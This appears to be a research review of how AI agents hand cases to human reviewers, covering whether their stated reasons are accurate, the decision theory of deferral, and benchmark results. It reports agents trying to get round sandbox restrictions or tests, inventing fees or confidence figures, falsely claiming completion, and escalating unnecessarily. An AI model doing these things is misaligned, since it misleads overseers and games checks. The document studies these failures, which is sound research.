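# When an AI agent hands a case to a human reviewer: whether its stated reason is correct, and what a wrong reason does to the reviewer

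## What an escalation says, and the ways its reason can be wrong

An AI agent is a software system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. It can look up an account, edit a file or send a payment. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. Companies rarely let an agent finish every case alone. An agent escalates a case when it stops and passes the case to a person, called the reviewer, to decide. It usually also gives a stated reason, which is what it tells the reviewer about why it escalated. A reviewer with a long queue has good cause to check first whatever the stated reason mentions, so a wrong reason can do harm even when the agent was right to stop.

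In an invented example, a bank customer orders a transfer of £4,800. The bank's agent holds the transfer because the payee's account details changed that morning, but it tells the reviewer that the amount exceeds the customer's daily limit. The reviewer looks up the limit, finds that the bank has raised it, and releases the money to a fraudster.

The reviewer in this case was careful enough to check the agent's claim and reject it, so this was not overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. But the reviewer mistakenly assumed that the limit was the only thing in question. If the agent had given no reason, the reviewer might have read the case from the top and noticed the new account number.

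### How an agent comes to escalate

The trigger is the rule, error or estimate that actually caused the escalation. Often it is a fixed rule. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, describes a support agent that has to request human review because the credit it proposes for a customer exceeds a policy threshold. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, marks irreversible actions such as fund transfers in advance, and the agent may not take them without permission. A rule like this can be part of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and can record them independently of the model.

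Tool errors are another common trigger. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke the environment in one of twelve ways. In one task, the source code folder is read-only and owned by the system administrator, so the agent cannot save its fix and only a person with higher privileges can restore access. Liang and colleagues also include cases where the agent gets stuck in a loop or runs out of permitted steps.

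An agent can also escalate because its estimated confidence is low. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an agent that estimates its probability of being correct and escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error would be compared with using the reviewer's time. Liang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 in a simulated demonstration, where the agent could not tell which of two configuration files was in use and asked an engineer to choose.

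Finally, the user may ask for a person, either directly or in effect by persisting with a request. The escalation check in *SCOPE* (2026) treats a handoff as warranted once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, whether by repeating it word for word, rephrasing it, or complaining that nothing has helped.

Some handoffs are started by a separate algorithm or a human supervisor instead of the agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba's online marketplace Taobao in which a separate algorithm watched the agent's chats and passed risky ones to human supervisors, who could also take over on their own judgement. The agent in such a system may have no access to what triggered the handoff.

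The trigger and the stated reason can therefore come from different parts of the system, which causes much of the trouble. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, includes an example handoff to an "Escalation agent" with a developer-defined text field named "reason". The language model fills in the field when it calls the handoff, and the developer's code prints the text. Nothing in the example checks that text against a rule, an error or a confidence score. The text may be accurate, but a log that stores it contains the model's account of the trigger.

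In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent reviewed 60 cases that a statistical classifier had already scored. The researchers then applied a rule that sent a case to human review if the agent asked to escalate it, or if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent had been wrong in both. Two cases are too few to establish the rule, particularly since the researchers chose it after seeing where the agent failed. The agent also often wrote a coherent rationale even when it changed a decision in the wrong direction. A reviewer who received only such a rationale would have read a fluent argument for the wrong verdict, with no mention that the agent's disagreement with the classifier had triggered the review.

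### What the reviewer receives

The handoff record is everything the reviewer receives: the reason, the evidence, the actions the agent has taken, what remains unverified, and the request. Designers differ in how much of this they ask for. Liang and colleagues ask for three items, which are why the agent is asking, what happened, and what the person needs to do. The ticket that Chen and colleagues gave their coding agents has fields for the blocker, the evidence observed, recovery attempts, why outside help is necessary, the help requested, and when work can resume.

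Other lists vary with the kind of work. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff*, a trade-press article on customer service, adds the transcript, the account history and any risk or policy flags, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design in which a second agent monitors the first, includes partial outputs, the state of the task at the moment of failure, and a summary naming the specific trigger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also lists the owner of the decision, the outcome at stake, the available options, the reason automation cannot decide, and the event that will restart the work.

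These are design recommendations, and a longer form does not by itself produce a better decision. Every list includes the reason for the escalation in some form. But neither the three items of Liang and colleagues nor the lists in TechTarget and *Agentic Metacognition* include a separate entry for what the agent has *not* verified. That entry would have been the useful one for the bank's reviewer, since "no one has confirmed the new account details with the payee" points to the danger whatever the agent says about limits.

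A record also has to show that the agent meant to stop. Shahid and colleagues observe that in current systems, an agent's abstention can look the same as a timeout. Their protocol requires that a deliberate refusal to decide be distinguishable from silence, failure or low-confidence output.

### Right and wrong escalations, right and wrong reasons

An escalation is right when the case needed a person's decision. The reason given is correct when it is true of the case and identifies what needs the reviewer's attention. If the case needed no escalation, a correct reason still points the reviewer to the fact that settles it. Whether the escalation is right and whether its reason is correct are independent, so there are four combinations, shown here with invented cases from the same bank.

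| | Correct reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right escalation** | The agent holds the £4,800 transfer and writes that the payee's details changed that morning. The reviewer rings the payee on an old number and discovers the fraud. | The agent holds the same transfer and writes that the amount exceeds the daily limit. The reviewer checks the limit and releases the money. |
| **Wrong escalation** | The agent holds a rent payment and writes that the landlord's account number is new. A note on the file shows that staff have already confirmed it. The reviewer reads the note and releases the payment. | The agent holds the rent payment after a lookup fails, and writes that the landlord is on a fraud list. The reviewer starts an investigation and the rent arrives late. |

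Whether an escalation is right can depend on its timing. Chen and colleagues call it a premature handoff when the agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried a reasonable recovery. Under their rules, for example, an agent that gets an import error because a software package is missing must have tried and failed to install or download the package before it hands off the case. The opposite failure, over-persistence, is continuing after the evidence shows that only outside help can solve the problem.

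Pressure from a user can also lead an agent to escalate wrongly. *XYEval* (2026) gives an example from a simulated airline service desk, where a customer demands full compensation for a completed flight and insists on a supervisor. The agent has the relevant policy but unhelpfully transfers the customer to a person. "The customer is demanding a supervisor" would have been a true reason for that transfer.

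Each cell of the table adds one to the bank's count of escalations, whether or not the agent's reason is correct. Adding the reviewer's verdict can make the figures more misleading. The reviewer released the £4,800, so the bank's figures show an unnecessary hold until the customer reports the loss. A manager who tuned the agent on those figures would teach it to let such transfers through.

Researchers often improve on counting escalations by judging whether each one was warranted. The check in *SCOPE* marks the agent right if it escalated a case that warranted it or kept one that did not. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ask a model for a prediction with a one-sentence explanation, then ask it to decide whether to act or escalate, and they score that decision. Both methods distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns, so the bank's disastrous handoff would pass. These studies were designed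 to measure the decision to escalate, so a high score on them gives no assurance about the reasons.

Even the rows can be hard to label. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes telecom cases in which an agent correctly traces a fault to a locked SIM card and transfers the user to a person because it can't fix the problem itself. Language-model judges sometimes marked such a conversation as a success, and sometimes as a failure solely because the agent had transferred the user. Harder tasks need more transfers, so this inconsistency affects them most.

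Sorting escalations by trigger shows some differences that a total hides. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found that human intervention preserved service quality when the algorithm escalated a problem beyond the agent's ability, but did less well when the customer's frustration triggered the escalation. Workers sent fewer messages in chats with frustrated customers and were less active in looking for a solution. The categories describe what triggered the handoff, but don't show whether the worker received a correct reason.

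### Four faults in a reason

A reason may be **false about the case**, as when the agent said the transfer exceeded the limit and it did not. The reason is still false even if the decision was right. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this principle when grading customer-service agents. An agent that rightly refuses a refund but invents a fee, a deadline or a system limitation to explain the refusal has still made a false claim. The reviewer can often catch a false statement by checking the file, as the bank's reviewer did, but catching it does not protect against a danger elsewhere in the case.

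A reason is **unfaithful to the trigger** when it doesn't name what actually made the agent stop, whether or not that trigger was sound. The bank's agent stopped because of the changed details but named the limit, so its reason was unfaithful as well as false. A reviewer can't detect this fault from the case file, which describes the customer and the payee but not what made the agent stop. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) collected 108 passages in which an agent explained why it would not treat doubtful customer records as eligible. Although many of the arguments were good, the paper treats the passages as behaviour, not as proof of what caused the refusals, and bases its claims on the logged actions.

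A reason may be **incomplete**. Suppose the transfer really had exceeded the limit, and the agent reported that but left out the new account details. Every word would be true, but the reviewer could still approve an exception and lose the money. An omission this serious makes the reason incorrect, while a smaller one may only slow the reviewer down. Chen and colleagues found incomplete reasons in their coding tickets, which they had a language model judge. The tickets almost always named the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified.

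The reason, or the account around it, may also be **wrong about what the agent has already done**. The bank's agent might write that it has confirmed the new details with the payee when its call failed, or that it has stopped the transfer when the money has already gone. *BABA-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that pursue long cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. Claude Opus 5's claims of completion were the most reliable, but only 88% of them were right. These were closing reports, not escalations, and the people labelling them agreed only moderately at first, but a reviewer who takes over a case depends on the same kind of statement.

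A stated reason can be faithful or correct without being both. If the bank's agent reads an out-of-date limit and holds the £4,800 transfer only because it exceeds that limit, the reason "The amount exceeds the daily limit" is **faithful yet incorrect**. It names the real trigger, but the amount is within the current limit. A bare report of low confidence can fail in a less obvious way, because it may describe the trigger exactly without indicating which part of the case the reviewer should examine.

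Now suppose the fraud-screening tool times out and a fixed rule holds every transfer until it recovers. When asked for a reason, the model reads the file and reports the new account details. Its reason is **correct yet unfaithful**, because those details point to the fraud but didn't cause the hold. The reviewer looks in the right place and stops the fraud. But nobody learns that the screening tool is down, and the next held transfer may contain no such obvious clue. Correctness protects the reviewer in a single decision, but faithfulness matters more to whoever has to repair the agent or predict what it will do next.

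Different parts of this problem need different kinds of evidence. Decision theory can show when a handoff is worthwhile and what a correct reason adds, given assumptions about errors and reviewers. Tests of agents can measure whether escalations and reports are accurate when the right answers are known, and causal tests can examine whether a stated reason reflects what led the agent to escalate. Experiments on people can isolate how a wrong reason affects a decision, while observing real handoffs shows what happens in ordinary work, usually with less certainty about why. Audit logs, which are time-ordered records of consequential actions kept for later checking, can establish what an agent did but can't establish why on their own.

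## When to escalate, and what a reason is worth: the decision theory

The simplest theory of escalation treats it as a trade-off between the reviewer's time and the harm the agent could do by acting alone. A review takes up a person's time even when the agent was about to act correctly. Acting without review does harm only if the agent is wrong, but that harm may be great.

### The escalation threshold

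DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write c_l for the cost of a review and c_w for the cost of a wrong action, and assume that c_w is larger. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right. Escalating costs c_l for certain. Acting costs c_w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. The agent should escalate when the review is cheaper, that is, when c_l < (1 − p)c_w. Rearranging gives the rule:

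escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%.

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of p, which may be biased. Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, and a wrong action is as bad as four reviews, so the threshold for acting is 75%. When its true chance is 65%, it estimates 75% and acts. The expected loss from acting is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 reviews, which is 0.4 more than the one review that escalating would have required. At a true chance of 70%, the agent still wrongly acts, but the excess loss falls to 0.2. At 90%, the bias does no harm because the agent should act anyway. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers, noting that with a threshold of 80%, it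 makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

An underconfident agent wastes reviews instead. If its true chance of being right is 80% and it estimates 70%, it uses one review to avoid an expected loss of 0.8 reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction, and the models they tested erred in both. A larger bias affects more cases and increases the loss in the worst of them, so doubling the bias quadruples the waste if cases are spread evenly around the threshold. Higher stakes also increase the waste. When an error is as bad as using twenty reviews, an agent that is overconfident by 10 points will act at a true chance of 85%, where the expected loss is three reviews.

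### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters, and set weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he described an optimum rule for rejecting a character and related the rejection rate to the error rate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) states that for rejection to be worthwhile, its penalty must be greater than that of a correct prediction and less than that of a wrong one. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should predict only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Setting c to c_l/c_w gives the escalation threshold above.

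*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed using separate thresholds for different classes of data.

A fixed penalty for rejection doesn't depend on who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced it with the loss the person would incur on that case, and called the approach learning to defer. Rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case. The paper's example is a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its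 uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when only accuracy counts, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This rule leaves out the burden of review, which they also allow for by adding a penalty for consulting the expert.

Learning to defer therefore allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model does not, because it defines the right answer as whatever the human prefers. By that definition, the bank's reviewer was right to release the £4,800.

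None of these rules has a term for what the agent tells the reviewer. In the framework of Madras and colleagues, the model sends only the word PASS, and the reviewer's accuracy depends on the case and any extra information they have. Within that framework, the reviewer would be equally accurate with a right reason, a wrong one or none.

### Adding the reason

The missing term is easy to add. The model below is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

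Suppose that an escalated case contains a fault. The reviewer finds it with probability 0.95 if the agent gives a right reason, 0.60 if it gives none, and 0.20 if it gives a wrong one. If a share a of the agent's reasons are right, the reviewer's overall chance of finding the fault is 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a). Giving reasons is better than giving none when this exceeds 0.60, which happens when

a > (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40/0.75, or about 53%.

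An agent whose reasons are right only half the time would do better to hand over its cases without explanation.

Reasons that are correct 90% of the time help a reviewer a great deal. Out of 1,000 faulty cases, a reviewer with no reasons misses 400. With reasons, the reviewer misses 45 of the 900 cases where the reason is correct and 80 of the 100 where it is wrong, for a total of 125. But the 10% of cases with wrong reasons account for 64% of those misses.

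The accuracy of the agent's reason also affects when it should escalate, because a review prevents an error only if the reviewer finds it. Let q be the reviewer's chance of finding a fault, and assume that the reviewer never spoils a sound action. A review then reduces the expected loss from errors by (1 − p)q·c_w, and the agent should escalate when p < 1 − c_l/(q·c_w). When q = 1, this is the original rule. The table shows the results for c_w = 4c_l.

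| Share of reasons that are right | Misses per 1,000 faulty cases | Share of misses that follow a wrong reason | Escalate when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 400 | – | 58% |
| 50% | 425 | 94% | 57% |
| 75% | 238 | 84% | 67% |
| 90% | 125 | 64% | 71% |
| 100% | 50 | 0% | 74% |

If every reason were wrong, q would be 0.20, and escalating would not be worthwhile even for an agent that was certain to be mistaken, because the review would cost 1 and save an average of 0.8. The agent should then leave out the reason, since a review without one saves up to 2.4.

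The break-even accuracy depends heavily on how well reviewers do without a stated reason. If they find 85% of faults on their own, the break-even rises from 53% to 87%. A bank that sends its escalations to its best investigators would need reasons that are correct much more often than one that sends them to new staff, assuming that a wrong reason misleads both groups equally.

The agent can also apply the break-even to single cases. If it can estimate the probability that its reason is right, it should give the reason when that estimate is above 53% and otherwise escalate without one. In the example with 90% accuracy, an agent that withheld all 100 wrong reasons would reduce the misses from 125 to 85. This requires the agent to be well calibrated about its reasons, which it may not be even if it is well calibrated about its actions.

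To use the model, a company would have to measure how often the agent gives the correct reason when it escalates a faulty case. Those cases are probably harder than average, so a figure from routine work could be too high.

### Published models of advice and explanation

The closest published model is in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). The system chooses which expert should handle a case and which piece of information that expert should get, such as a retrieved passage or extra details of a transaction. Each piece has a fee and is worth sending to a given expert only if it is expected to reduce that expert's loss by more than the fee. If the information is the agent's reason, the fee is zero, and the loss is a missed fault, this is the same test as the 53% break-even.

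In that framework, the option of advice can never make the best policy worse, because the system can always send nothing. An agent that must give a reason with every handoff lacks that protection. The system of Montreuil and colleagues also selects from outside sources before seeing their contents, whereas an agent writes its own reason, so the same misreading of the case can make both its action and its explanation wrong.

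Montreuil and colleagues also found that such a system can learn to choose the wrong expert if it is trained on the product of a routing loss and an advice loss. Suppose one expert's expected cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no advice, but the trained system can choose the second, because the product penalizes the first expert for bad advice that the system would never send. For handoffs, this suggests that a developer should not train the choice of reviewer and the choice of message with separate losses that are multiplied together.

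In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it improves the reader's decision. Their ideal reader knows how often each signal accompanies each state of the world, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove that this reader gains nothing from an explanation computed only from a prediction and case details the reader already has, because the explanation can only repeat that information or lose some of it.

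This result limits what the illustration can show. A reason that points to a line in the case file would neither help nor harm an ideal reader, who would have taken in the whole file. The illustration's values of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20 differ only because real reviewers fall short of that ideal. However, the proof doesn't cover a reason that gives information that isn't in the file. A faithful reason can therefore help even an ideal reader, for example by reporting that the fraud-screening tool timed out or by accurately listing the agent's own actions.

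Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as real people's average score with it minus their average score without it, and they note that this value can be negative. In the illustration, it is +0.275 when the reasons are correct 90% of the time and −0.025 when they are correct 50% of the time.

They calculated this value for two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effect of explanations ranged from −2 to +1 points. The result for random highlighting suggests that some of the benefit in the first task did not come from the explanation's content. Researchers who compare right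 reasons only with no reasons could mistake that kind of benefit for the value of being right, so they should also include a group that receives wrong reasons.

### Does a reviewer behave as the model assumes?

The illustration assumes that the reviewer follows the reason, has too little time to check everything else, and cannot tell a right reason from a wrong one. It also assumes that the figure for "no reason" is stable, and two experiments on deferral cast doubt on that.

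In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people to judge whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on every image. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when a message told them only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people expect a hard image and concentrate.

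Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". When the AI deferred on a condition, these clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The AI still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention to those. The cases without AI always came first, which could also have contributed to the difference.

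If an unexplained handoff lowered detection by 11 points, as it did for these clinicians, the 0.60 in the illustration would become 0.49 and the break-even would fall to 39%. If it raised detection by 3.5 points, as in the wildlife study, the break-even would be 58%. The comparison is loose, since missing a treatment differs from missing an agent's fault, but it shows that the baseline should come from people who receive an unexplained handoff. People working without AI may perform quite differently.

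In the wildlife study, seeing the AI's prediction raised people's agreement with it by only 8 points on average, and by more when they were unsure of their own judgement. Weak influence makes reasons matter less, but it does not change how often they must be right to break even. If one reviewer in five follows the reason and the others ignore it, a right reason raises detection from 0.60 to 0.67 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.52, so the break-even is still 53%.

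If wrong messages have more influence than right ones, a message has to be right more often to be worth showing. Bondi and colleagues found that showing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. With those effects, predictions would have to be right about 63% of the time to be worth showing. The AI was right on only 57.7% of the images it deferred in the full test set. However, the study tested predictions rather than reasons, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other data or for people with different expertise. Experiments that pair right advice with a wrong reason test the effect of a wrong reason more directly.

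A reviewer with time to spare could check whatever the reason mentions and then read the rest of the case. If half of the reviewers given a wrong reason did this, and then found faults as often as reviewers given no reason, detection after a wrong reason would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and the break-even would drop to 36%. But the extra reading would also raise the cost of each review. If that cost doubled, the basic escalation threshold would fall from 75% to 50%, and the agent would handle many more doubtful cases alone. Neither experiment reproduced a working queue, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may feel more pressure in practice than in an online survey. Observation of real handoffs in hospitals is better evidence about the effects of time pressure.

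**Telling right reasons from wrong ones.** A reviewer who disregards half of all reasons, right and wrong alike, halves both the benefit and the harm, so the break-even stays at 53%. Training or interface changes that only lower trust in the agent would not change it either. Disregarding half of the wrong reasons and none of the right ones would lower it to 36%, but the reviewer would still have to keep looking after rejecting a reason, which the bank's reviewer failed to do. Experiments on what makes people check therefore need to report responses to right and wrong advice separately.

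## Tests of agents: are their escalations and reports accurate?

In the illustration, an agent's reasons did more good than harm only if they were right more than 53% of the time. To compare a real agent with a threshold like this, researchers must give it cases whose faults they already know and check what it reports. Several large tests come close to doing this, but most measure whether an agent stops at the right moment, and only a few compare its reports with the facts.

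### How readily models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight AI models on records of real human decisions. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a user would rate more highly. Most prompts included a clue from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The clue indicated how accurate a prediction for that kind of case was likely to be. After making its prediction, the AI model had to either act on it or escalate the case.

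All eight models escalated less often when the clue was more reliable, but their overall rates differed widely. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were always correct. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a higher threshold of 91%, but in the Qwen3.5 family the larger model had the higher threshold, at 81% compared with 56%.

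None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not include the cost of an error or a review. But a company could greatly lengthen its reviewers' queue by switching its agent to another model from the same supplier, even if its rules stayed the same.

The researchers also estimated the confidence that each model's behaviour implied. They removed the clue, recorded how often the model escalated, and looked up the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with the clue. In 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, this implied accuracy was higher than the real one. The method is indirect, since anything else that made a model escalate less without the clue would also look like overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but for individual types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too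 high.

Stating the costs helped some models. When a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate if its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases when the prompt left out this cost ratio and 63.9% when the prompt included it. Extended reasoning alone left the figure at 61.9%, but reasoning and cost information together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. Both models still made some wrong choices, even though the prompt gave the accuracy as well as the costs.

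### A correct calculation from an invented number

Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. Each answer converted the accuracy given in the clue to an error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of one review. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

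When the researchers then removed the clue, the model kept the same format and filled in its own accuracy figure, typically 75–85%. Its arithmetic stayed correct, and it still made the right decision in about 84% of the hotel and loan cases.

A false figure can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a model's real accuracy is 65%, but it invents a figure of 80%. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 20 = 4 reviews by the invented figure and 0.35 × 20 = 7 by the real one. Both are more than one review, so the model rightly escalates. If an error is only as bad as four reviews, the expected loss is 0.8 by the invented figure, so the model acts, but 1.4 by the real one, so it should have escalated. The experiment followed this pattern, with decisions staying correct at extreme ratios of error loss to review loss, but at a ratio of four the model was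 right only 48–68% of the time.

When one error counts as much as 20 reviews, the agent in the example is right to escalate but gives a false reason. It tells the reviewer that the prediction has an 80% chance of being right, when the true chance is 65%. Checking the calculation would not reveal the mistake, because each step follows from the one before. The reviewer would have to ask where the 80% came from.

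This model would score 84% on a test of its decisions alone, even though the accuracy figures it gave had no source in the prompt. The result does not show how often agents invent figures in ordinary use, because it comes from one small model that the researchers had trained to follow a rigid form and then deprived of the input the form requires. But an agent could be in a similar position if a handoff form has a compulsory confidence field and the agent has no figure to enter.

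### Stopping when the task cannot be finished

The coding tests by Chen and colleagues, called ImpasseBench, consist of 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six of the twelve planted faults are lasting barriers that only outside help can remove, such as a read-only disk. Three prevent testing but let the agent edit the code. Two clear up after one or two failed calls. In the remaining condition, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an escalation tool, and could take up to 80 steps each time. This produced 19,371 trajectories, each of which is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the responses it received in one task.

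To judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late, the researchers had to define when it had enough evidence to stop. For each fault, they wrote a card that lists this evidence and is hidden from the agent. Ordinary software then reads the trajectory and marks the first step by which the agent has encountered enough consecutive failures, seen a sign of their cause and, where the card requires it, tried and failed to recover.

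For a read-only disk, one explicit error message is enough. If the agent loses its connection to the sandbox, the isolated environment in which its code runs, the card requires three failed calls in a row. The temporary version of this fault produces the same message twice and then clears. If an administrator owns the source folder, the agent must have had a write refused and either looked up the owner or failed to change the permissions. These cut-offs are conventions of the experiment, and meeting them does not prove that a repair is impossible.

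Without the escalation tool, agents facing lasting barriers found enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up all 80 steps. With the tool, they made 17.5 further calls on average, and 6.7% of runs used up all the steps. Some agents used the extra steps to try to get round the restriction or the tests. Every such attempt that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The tool cut the share of runs with such an attempt from 3.89% to 0.68%.

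Agents without the tool could already stop honestly by ending the task and marking the repair as unverified, so having a way to stop doesn't by itself explain the improvement. But the tool came with instructions on when to use it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions.

The tool also led to a few mistaken escalations. In one condition, the sandbox rejected two calls and then worked again. Ten of 816 runs with the tool escalated anyway, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, and all ten handed over an empty repair. In all ten, the first error came from the file editor. The two models that made these escalations had 14 other runs that began with an editor error and continued. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. An agent that reported an outage in one of the ten runs would have accurately described what it had just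 seen, but the next call would have worked.

### What the tickets said

Agents that used the tool filled in a ticket, and Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets about lasting barriers. The model scored how fully each ticket specified the blocker, the agent's progress, the help requested, and the condition for resuming work. It also rated whether the recipient could act on the ticket at once. It found that 99.7% of tickets fully specified the blocker and 74.1% were sufficient for the recipient to act. Of the insufficient tickets, 97.3% fell short on progress, the weakness described earlier.

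The judge was given the repair task and the ticket, but not the trajectory or the planted fault. The 99.7% therefore means only that the ticket clearly described *a* blocker, and a clear description of the wrong one would also have received full marks. The judge was also one of the eight models under test, and its own tickets received the highest share of sufficient ratings. It was not told which model had written each ticket, and Terra's tickets may really have been the best, but the researchers had not measured how well the judge's ratings agreed with human ones.

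Chen and colleagues tried to check the facts by having a second call to the model compare each ticket with the trajectory. In some cases, an agent correctly reported that the sandbox was unavailable, but the checker called this false because a command had succeeded before the sandbox failed. They withheld the scores from this check, so they give no overall rate of true and false statements in the tickets.

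A simpler grade gives some idea of how often the agents named the right fault. Software searched each final report for a statement of the planted fault and a piece of evidence the agent had seen in that run. The table's last column shows how often reports contained both when agents had the escalation tool. It covers all runs with lasting barriers, including those that ended without a ticket.

| Model | Ran out of steps, without → with the tool | Runs with a ticket | Tickets rated sufficient | Runs whose report matched the planted fault |
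|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 93.7% | 69.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 82.0% | 52.7% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 68.9% | 59.9% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% → 0% | 49.4% | 72.4% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% → 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% | 80% |

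Runs that used up their steps had no final report and counted as misses. Without those runs, the match rate is at least 95% for every model except the two Qwen models, which stay at about 78% and 80%. Some of the remaining misses were correct diagnoses. In 642 reports about a lost sandbox, from runs with and without the tool, the agent named the right fault but the software found no matching evidence. In nine of these, the match failed only because of a full stop after a file path.

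These rates are far above the 53% break-even in the illustration, but ImpasseBench made the fault easy to name. Each task had one planted fault, and most of the lasting barriers produced an error message that pointed to the cause. In the bank's case, the change to the payee's account details caused no error, and the case file also contained an out-of-date limit that looked like a good reason to stop. ImpasseBench does not test whether an agent can pick out the danger from several plausible reasons.

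In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues graded tickets more strictly. They tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that had escalated least, and added a monitor to the harness. When the monitor detected a pattern, such as a refused write and a refused permission change on a file owned by an administrator, it sent the agent a reminder listing those observations and offered a ticket template with the errors and attempted commands already filled in. If the agent escalated, a script removed the fault and let it continue. A ticket counted as "ready" only if the trajectory supported its diagnosis, its quoted errors and claimed attempts were real, its fields were complete, and the agent needed outside help when it filed the ticket.

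| Planted fault (102 runs each way) | Escalations, without → with the monitor's reminders | Ready tickets | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only disk | 2 → 14 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 7 |
| Full disk | 3 → 14 | 0 → 3 | 1 → 9 |
| Source not writable | 4 → 79 | 0 → 73 | 2 → 43 |
| Source not readable | 12 → 51 | 0 → 24 | 4 → 26 |
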